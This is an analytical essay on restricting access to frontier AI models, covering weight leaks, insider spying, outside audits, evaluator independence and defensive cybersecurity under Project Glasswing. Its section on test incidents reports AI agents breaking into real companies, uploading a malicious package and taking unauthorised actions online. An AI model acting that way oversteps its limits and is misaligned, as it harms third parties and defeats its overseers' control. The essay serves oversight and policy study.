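The clearest leaks of model weights so far came after developers shared the weights with outsiders. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public forum, where anyone could download them. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

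Vetting is unlikely to prevent such leaks if hundreds of people receive a copy and any one of them can spread it. If each of 500 recipients had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 39%. Cutting the group to 50 would lower that to 5%. So when weights leave the developer's control, a smaller group clearly reduces the risk of leaks, and not sharing the weights at all reduces it further.

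Mythos Preview leaked in a less damaging way. A small group in a private online channel began using it the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak at another company. It reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, but it used it continuously and still had access about two weeks later.

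The group was able to use the model, but there is no indication in these accounts that it obtained the weights, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Anthropic could therefore still end the access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. But the case undermines the assumption that a short list of customers means few possible users. Anthropic had carefully chosen about 50 organisations, and the group still got in through a contractor's systems.

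### Employees who stole or allegedly spied

Courts have convicted employees of stealing AI secrets, though not of stealing the weights of a frontier model. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had taken thousands of pages about the chips, software and data centres that Google uses to train and run AI models, while he was secretly involved with technology companies in China. Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret and later received a presidential pardon.

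Ding's case shows a limitation of guarding only the weights. Stolen weights let a thief run one model, which will be obsolete within a year or two, but knowledge of how to build the computing systems could help a rival train many models. Many more engineers need that knowledge than need to touch the weights, so a company can't restrict it as tightly without slowing its work.

In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company found the device on 30 September, identified the employee and went to the FBI. It has since dismissed the engineer, who it said showed no sign of having improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The charge covers trying to intercept conversations, even unsuccessfully,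 so it doesn't establish that the device captured any.

The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November and faces up to five years in prison if convicted, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family and preparing to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). They also say the Saudi government originally paid for the family's one-way tickets and a member of the Saudi military later rebooked the wife and child. The defence says he is a relative by marriage and the wife left because of a visa problem. The criminal complaint does not explain what the engineer meant to do with any recordings.

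If the allegations are true, excluding the engineer from sensitive meetings did not remove the threat. The engineer worked on OpenAI's products and had no permission to enter the room, but was already inside the building. After company cameras recorded the engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September, OpenAI installed a camera inside it. The FBI says this camera recorded the engineer checking behind the television where the device had been. Restricting who may hear a secret can make the meeting more attractive to spy on, so the company also has to watch the people it excludes.

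### Suppliers and partners

Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up, entered Anthropic's business systems without an insider's help. Its AI agents exploited weaknesses in business software from other companies, and Cathedral said they found a way in within 12 hours. Anthropic responded that the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*).

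Cathedral said it reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. It said the researchers did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. 凤凰网's longer account, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that the internal messages included discussions of advanced models. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

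The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating it and breaking the rules of the programme it was testing under, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral sells security products and gains from an alarming result, and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post, thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

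The intrusion did not expose the weights, which suggests that the separation between Anthropic's business systems and its models held. But personnel records and internal messages could help a spy work out who has access to the weights and who might be open to recruitment. Giving fewer people access makes this information more useful, because the spy has fewer people to investigate.

Partner organisations widen the circle again. Project Glasswing has roughly 200 members with up to 25 users each, so as many as 5,000 people could have access to Mythos. Their work also produces lists of software flaws, some of them still unfixed, and an employee could sell this information without using the model. A partner that lets only 25 people use Mythos may need to share its findings with hundreds of engineers who must fix the code.

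## Does restricted access weaken outside scrutiny?

Limiting a model to a short list of approved users gives a developer fewer people to vet and watch, but also fewer who might notice faults it has missed. Academics, hobbyists and rival companies often find faults in AI products and usually need access to do so, so restricting a model weakens this kind of scrutiny. It has much less effect on scrutiny of a developer's training methods, monitoring and internal tests, which ordinary customers never see. The most serious incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 happened during internal tests, and outsiders could investigate them properly only with the developer's permission.

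### What outsiders do and what they need

External scrutiny is testing and criticism of a model by people its developer does not employ or control. They look for flaws, check the developer's claims and repeat its experiments. An ordinary account is enough for much of this work. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports that they recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

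Many researchers who find a flaw have no clear way to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI is far behind software security in this respect. It proposes a standard report form, disclosure programmes that legally protect researchers who test in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports on, since a trick that works on one model often works on others. Protecting researchers matters even more when a model is restricted, because a researcher who loses access can't get the same model elsewhere.

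Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside audits of leading models were too shallow because most auditors could only send prompts and read the answers. Auditors who can also inspect a model's weights and internal calculations can search systematically for inputs that make it fail, or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Access to the developer's code, documentation and internal test results helps them decide where to look. To protect the weights, they suggested letting auditors work remotely or on the company's premises without taking a copy.

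| Task | What an outsider needs | Effect of a gated release |
|---|---|---|
| Find ways past the safeguards | Ordinary use | Only approved users can try, unless there is also a public version |
| Measure a dangerous ability | Use with safeguards lifted, and money for many attempts | Only approved users can do it |
| Repeat a published experiment | The same version of the model | Only approved users can do it, until the developer retires that version |
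| Examine or retrain the model | The weights, or a service that exposes them | Little, because customers of a closed model rarely have this |
| Check training, monitoring and past incidents | Internal records and interviews with staff | None, because customers never have this |

Wide use also reveals rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in a million prompts, an auditor who sends 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. The 5,000 or so people who might have access to Mythos, if each sent 100 prompts a day, would together see it about every two days. In a public service handling 100 million prompts a day, it would happen about 100 times a day, although somebody would still have to recognise the failure and report it.

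### What public evidence could settle about Mythos

In June 2026 Epoch AI used public evidence to examine whether Mythos Preview was the leap in hacking that Anthropic had announced, and found that it was for writing exploits. Combined benchmark scores put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range of three to 13 months), compared with about three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some sceptics had called the two models roughly equal based on scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received in April.

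Anthropic had also claimed that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding flaws, but this remained an open question. In May, 21 organisations using the model recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, or about 3.6 times as many. But Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. If the organisations searched 3.6 times as hard and found flaws in proportion, they could have got the same result with a model no better than the last one. Users' own accounts were also inconclusive. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as an elite security researcher. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned, said it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

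A simple experiment could have answered the question by giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and the same budget, then counting the real flaws each found. This would have required only ordinary use with the hacking safeguards lifted, which Epoch AI could not get without Anthropic's approval. Fable 5 launched two days before the review came out, but its safeguards blocked this kind of test. Restricted access was only part of the problem, though. Every public benchmark for finding flaws in source code had become too easy to separate the best models, and any of Anthropic's partners could have run the experiment and published the results.

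AISI, the British government's institute, did have access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. Epoch AI relied on AISI's tests of the April version. However, as Tom Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT, AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. More access to the model wouldn't have answered that question, because AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders.

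AISI's results were also less useful to others than they could have been. AISI published many scores only as charts, and Epoch AI had to read the numbers off them. For one simulated network, it gave the number of completed attacks but not the average progress, so Epoch AI had to leave that result out.

Open weights make a model's published results much easier to check. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat Anthropic's experiments on GLM-5.3, but few people can check the Mythos Preview scores that Anthropic published for comparison.

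### Three days of Fable 5

Fable 5 came under much wider scrutiny as soon as it went on sale on 9 June. At first Anthropic told users when a classifier had switched them to a weaker model, unless the switch was for suspected distillation. AI researchers objected that hiding those switches misled people, and two days later Anthropic apologised and began disclosing them, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

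On 12 June, Amazon alerted senior White House officials to a jailbreak, and the resulting government order led Anthropic to suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's bounty testers had found no universal jailbreak before the launch. Amazon's may have been narrower, so it doesn't prove that the testers did a poor job, but Amazon reported it after only three days of public use.

The Stimson Center argues more generally that openness improves oversight, because a large and varied community can spot problems that one company's staff would miss. Amazon is an odd example of such a community because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. It would have been among the first to get Fable 5 under a gated release too. The weakness was dangerous only because the public could use the model, so public testing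 mainly helps a developer that intends to sell its model widely anyway.

Having many users doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a broken safeguard. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap, so presumably nobody had reported it. Researchers have little reason to send a commercial service questions that might have exposed it, because they could lose their accounts. The legal protection that Longpre and colleagues proposed would be most useful for this kind of testing.

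### Models that broke into real systems during tests

During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported similar intrusions by Meta's and Google's models.

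Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected. In one test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

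Vetting customers could not have prevented these incidents, because no customer was involved. The earliest of Anthropic's four cases, in January, involved a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was not yet on sale. The incidents support Amos Toh's argument in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

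Customers couldn't have discovered the incidents either, since most of the evidence was in the developer's own logs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which happened in January. In August, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, Anthropic noticed that the search had left out some transcripts. Those transcripts contained the incident. METR hadn't found it, but preparing for an outside review led Anthropic to it.

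Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those without finding any new case of similar severity. Because Claude was judging its own behaviour, it could have missed problems that it also failed to recognise when it acted, so it would be worth having someone outside Anthropic repeat the search with a different model.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises criticism by Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of the configuration mistake rather than of misaligned goals, and later walked that letter back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) instead describes a security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit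 of a narrow task. Outsiders could not have judged which account was better without the transcripts.

But outside testers also contributed to the problem. An outside partner had built the misconfigured tests, and on 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own testing, for which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Testers often need the safeguards off to measure what a model can do, so each additional organisation that tests it this way creates another opportunity for something to go wrong and adds to E in Sotos's survival model. This is a good reason to limit tests without safeguards to groups that can contain the model, but it doesn't justify denying outsiders access to the records afterwards.

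### What METR learned inside Anthropic

In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in the previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using an internal version of the report that included material withheld from the public. Their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training would prevent a catastrophe.

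Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the withheld material made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who read only the public version, however carefully, would have overestimated it. A low risk rating that depends on models' limited abilities also needs frequent checking, because those abilities are growing fast.

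An earlier review shows how wide use of a model can help outsiders assess its risks. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed partly because of its own tests, and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. Opus 4.6 was on general sale, so many people could have made such a report. If only a few organisations had been able to use the model, the absence of reports would have been much weaker evidence.

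METR's deepest investigation, which lasted from August to October, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not have surprised them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump with Mythos.

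A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in mid-July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A few people with deep access can learn things that no number of ordinary users could, such as whether there is a flaw in the way a company monitors its own models. For flaws that ordinary users can find, enough users may do better than a few evaluators. Suppose five evaluators each have a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, and ordinary users who look for it each have a 0.1% chance. If everyone works independently, the evaluators have an 83% chance of finding it, 1,000 users have a 63% chance, and 5,000 users have a 99% chance. But if the five evaluators share the same methods and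 assumptions, together they may do little better than one.

### What the public doesn't get to see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Other experts' views would have been especially valuable, but those experts can't see the data.

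The case for keeping a flaw secret is that a published jailbreak works for anyone until the developer blocks it. With a hosted model, a researcher can report the flaw privately and publish after the developer has fixed it for everyone. With an open model, publishing may help attackers for as long as unrepaired copies remain in use, but it also warns people who rely on those copies and might not otherwise know about the flaw.

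Neither reason justifies permanent secrecy. A jailbreak report is much less dangerous once the jailbreak no longer works. Training data and methods lose commercial value as competitors catch up, which has recently taken months for hacking capabilities. Anthropic could probably release much of what it redacted in a year or two with little harm, but by then the evidence would be too old to affect decisions about current models.

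### Are evaluators independent if the developer chooses them?

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and office space. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Anthropic did have a veto over METR's review of the misalignment rating, but it did not use it or redact anything.

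Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

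METR took no payment from Anthropic for investigating the company's research, apart from free use of its models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs Anthropic's cooperation for the next investigation. Gyges is right that METR can't act as a regulator, since it can't order the company to change anything, but it can still provide useful evidence.

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all three of these reviews, but this is weak evidence about its independence. An independent evaluator that disagreed with a company 20% of the time would still agree three times in a row 51% of the time, while a compliant one that disagreed 5% of the time would do so 86% of the time. METR's criticisms are better evidence, because a compliant evaluator would hardly have told the public that Anthropic had miscounted its own survey or that its monitoring looked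 weaker from the inside.

Choosing the evaluator can bias the result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five evaluators would each estimate a model's safety with a random error, and the company can guess which estimate will be most favourable. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the five estimates will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations too high. Bostrom and colleagues' unilateralist's curse works in the same way. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose METR for leniency, but a company could choose a lenient evaluator without asking anyone to lie.

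Government institutes avoid part of this problem, because a developer can't replace AISI with a friendlier British institute. But the developer can still decide what to show AISI unless the law requires it to share more. An evaluator that works with several companies also depends less on any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which compared the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, no redaction had been important to its conclusions.

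In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge for themselves what the evidence meant, trusting only that the evaluators weren't lying. They could also tell a demanding evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra cites METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which explained its methods in an appendix but left out its prompts and code. Six weeks after the essay appeared, METR published its study of Anthropic's research without most of the key evidence.

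## Does restricting access leave too few defenders?

People who defend computer systems need much the same AI abilities as attackers, so restricting a model to a short list of approved users shuts out defenders along with attackers. How much this weakens defence depends on what the excluded defenders could have done with the model. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, has so far found flaws much faster than people can fix them. Most organisations outside it lack the staff to check, repair and update their software, and access to Mythos would have solved only part of that problem.

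### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. Whether to restrict access to a capability depends on which side it helps more once both have it. A capability that helps defenders more reduces harm when it spreads widely, so restricting it for long does damage. Wide access to one that helps attackers more can be dangerous even when most users mean well.

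*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that "offence-defence balance" can also refer to the cost of attack and defence, the extent of the damage or the difficulty of attacking. The paper considers finding technology and policies that help defenders more useful than working out which side is ahead, since helping defenders is the goal in either case. But a developer deciding how widely to release a model still needs a rough idea of whether the release would help attackers or defenders more.

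In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modeled ground invasions and hacking. They found that when both sides invested more, the extra investment helped attackers if both were spending little and defenders if both were spending a lot. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) explains why this would happen in hacking. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, so the defender has to find them all. But software that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can leave the attacker with none.

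In a simple example, a program has ten serious flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability p, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. For each flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't is p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is therefore 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))<sup>10</sup>.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
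|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Cheap AI lets both attackers and defenders search harder for flaws, so attacks may succeed more often before they succeed less often. A head start can help a defender through the most dangerous period. If the defender already finds 90% of the flaws when the attacker finds 50%, the attacker has a 40% chance of getting in, compared with 99.7% if the defender still finds only 10%.

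The example assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If both sides find 90% of the flaws but the defender fixes only half of those it finds, the attacker's chance of finding at least one unfixed flaw rises from 61% to 99.9%. Real software also keeps changing, and new code brings new flaws, so a defender may never reach the bottom of the table.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents another model, which is less encouraging about heavy investment in defence. In it, attackers can use AI to undermine the defender's own AI. The more the defender invests, the more attackers can undermine, so an early advantage for defence can shrink as spending grows.

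### Patches and vaccines

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe considered the related question of when publishing knowledge does more for protection than for misuse. Publication adds little for attackers who would have learned the same thing anyway or can't put it into practice. It helps defenders most if they have the resources to look for a solution, a good solution exists, and they can get it to everyone cheaply.

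Software flaws often meet these conditions, which is why security researchers usually publish them after giving the supplier time to write a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume the same practice would be safe in their field.

Biology meets the conditions much less well. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December, and vaccinating the world took far longer. A software company, by contrast, can write a patch in days or weeks and copy it at almost no cost. Better AI doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because designing something harmful may be easier than finding a cure. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with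 a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

A six-month head start could therefore be long enough for many software repairs but for only part of the work on a vaccine. Some biological defences, such as better ventilation and screening of DNA orders, work against many threats and can be in place before a particular one appears. They don't require giving thousands of people a model that can help design pathogens. Excluding defenders therefore generally does less harm in biology than in software.

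### Giving defenders the capability first

Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier than everyone else, or with fewer safeguards. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a version of this for hacking capabilities. Developers would promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access by default to the most dangerous. Some defenders would still get the most dangerous ones, depending on their role and how mature their security is, so that they could prepare before attackers have something similar.

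OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a form of managed access, because OpenAI lets users do more as it trusts them more. By May, OpenAI was also offering defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model that the public could not use. Glasswing began closer to denial by default, and Anthropic has since moved towards managed access with its three verification tiers.

The tiers differ a great deal in how much they allow. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for customers outside the programme. They blocked 46 of the 50 for customers with Defense Access. They blocked none for customers with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

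Blocking attack tasks doesn't always hurt defenders, who may only want to read and repair code. But Anthropic accepts that the safeguards on its public models block most security work, and it is still trying to stop those safeguards from interfering with ordinary secure programming. Unvetted defenders therefore can't use the strongest model and get less help from the public ones.

### How many flaws have been fixed?

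By 22 May, six weeks after the launch, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Some fixed theirs quickly. Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. By the end of July, the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to a survey that covered only some partners.

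Outsiders can't tell how many of these flaws the partners have fixed. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software without announcing who found a flaw or how, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. The public figures cover a separate effort, Anthropic's own search of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the figures from Anthropic's dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) has published newer ones.

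| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the remaining reports, even if no new ones arrived.

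The backlog of real, serious flaws is smaller than that. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms. Others are recent or describe flaws that maintainers see no need to fix, and Anthropic may have missed some patches.

In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. By then, only 75 of the 530 it had reported were patched. The average presumably leaves out the other 455, which would make patching look faster than it was.

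Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that something about the data seemed "fishy" (Schneier, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). He objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic instead publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding. Outsiders can use it later to check that the company hasn't altered the finding, but they can't yet judge how serious the flaw is.

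VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 fixes. VulnCheck also noted that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings between early September and early November but recorded just 15 more fixes. Cornelißen checked these numbers and found them accurate but incomplete, because the 217 include only findings that Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed", while the 629 also include patches from maintainers who never answered the report. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and advertises its products at the end of the article, but even by the larger count, most reports have no known patch.

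Companies can patch flaws faster when the code is their own. In three weeks, Claude Security customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched from Anthropic's reports in seven months. Defenders without Mythos could evidently patch many flaws with weaker tools if they had the people and authority to change the code.

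### Why a found flaw is not a prevented attack

Finding a flaw prevents an attack only if the flaw is real, an attacker would otherwise have used it, the fix reaches the target in time, and the attacker has no other way in.

Most of the flaws that a model finds don't lead to a patch that hinders attackers. Reviewers checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious, and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. At that rate, 624 of every 1,000 such flaws would be serious. If maintainers patched 14% of those, the share of serious flaws that had been patched in May, they would fix 88. If attackers would have found one in ten of the patched flaws themselves, the patches would stop them from using about nine flaws, and only on systems whose owners installed the updates. The share patched has probably risen since May, and the one-in-ten figure is a guess. Fixing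 nine flaws could still be very valuable if one of them would have let an attacker shut down a power grid.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the findings are much use to attackers. But attackers would also exploit few of the flaws if Glasswing were working, because they have little chance to exploit a flaw that everyone has already fixed. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what attackers would have done without Glasswing.

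Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. This is the one prevented crime on record, and it had little to do with software flaws. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the partners' discoveries had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### One fix or 10,000?

Whether defenders outside the programme benefit from a repair depends heavily on how it reaches them. Firefox normally updates itself, so Mozilla's work also protects people with no connection to Glasswing. wolfSSL is a cryptography library used in billions of devices, and Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. wolfSSL's developers have patched the flaw, but device manufacturers still have to add the new version to their software, and the devices then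 have to be updated.

The table compares two imaginary products, each with 10,000 business customers. One is a payroll service that runs on its supplier's computers, and the other is factory software that each customer must update. Both suppliers have early access to a restricted model, find a serious flaw and release a fix two weeks later. Murphy and Stone cite a British government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In the example, 32% of the factory customers install the fix within two weeks, and 10% of the rest follow each month.

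| Time since the supplier found the flaw | Payroll customers exposed | Factory customers exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the fix, at two weeks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Just after the fix | 0 | 10,000 |
| One month | 0 | 6,800 |
| Six months | 0 | about 4,000 |

The payroll customers lose nothing by being outside the programme, at least for this flaw. Giving the factory customers the model wouldn't help much either, because they need time and staff to install a fix that already exists.

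Attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix, as the Firefox exploits built from public fixes showed, so releasing a fix can make customers who are slow to install it less safe. If attackers had only a 10% chance of discovering the factory flaw on their own within six months, then without the fix an average of 1,000 customers would be exposed at the six-month mark to a flaw attackers knew about. If attackers learn about the flaw from the fix, about 4,000 are exposed. The fix therefore leaves customers better off at that point only if the chance of independent discovery was above about 40%. That chance rises as capable models spread, which strengthens the case for releasing fixes early and for helping customers install them.

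Delays in installing software updates have already disrupted hospitals. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack affected at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. Microsoft already knew about the flaw, so better tools for finding it would not have helped those hospitals.

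### Who was left out?

In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing, with about 200 members, reached roughly one in a thousand of them even at the low end. Early access for suppliers partly makes up for this, but excluded defenders also have problems that no supplier can solve.

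Small firms often use custom software or connect standard products in unsafe ways. Murphy and Stone argue that many such "trailing-edge organizations" have got by with weak security because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI lowers the cost of each attack, so these firms may become worth attacking. A strong model could find their mistakes, but many also lack the staff to act on the results. Many businesses also haven't taken basic steps that don't require a frontier model. In the British figures, only 40% used two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

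Volunteer maintainers, by contrast, get more reports than they can handle. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes maintainers as under more stress than ever, while hospitals, banks and telephone companies depend on their code. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so they would have time to write patches. Anthropic had trouble keeping up too. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October but had reviewed only about 6,000.

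The new service, OSS Scanner, sends results that no human has reviewed to projects that agree to receive them. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports weren't security flaws and six were minor. The other nine were still waiting for an assessment. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it offers little to projects that have fallen behind.

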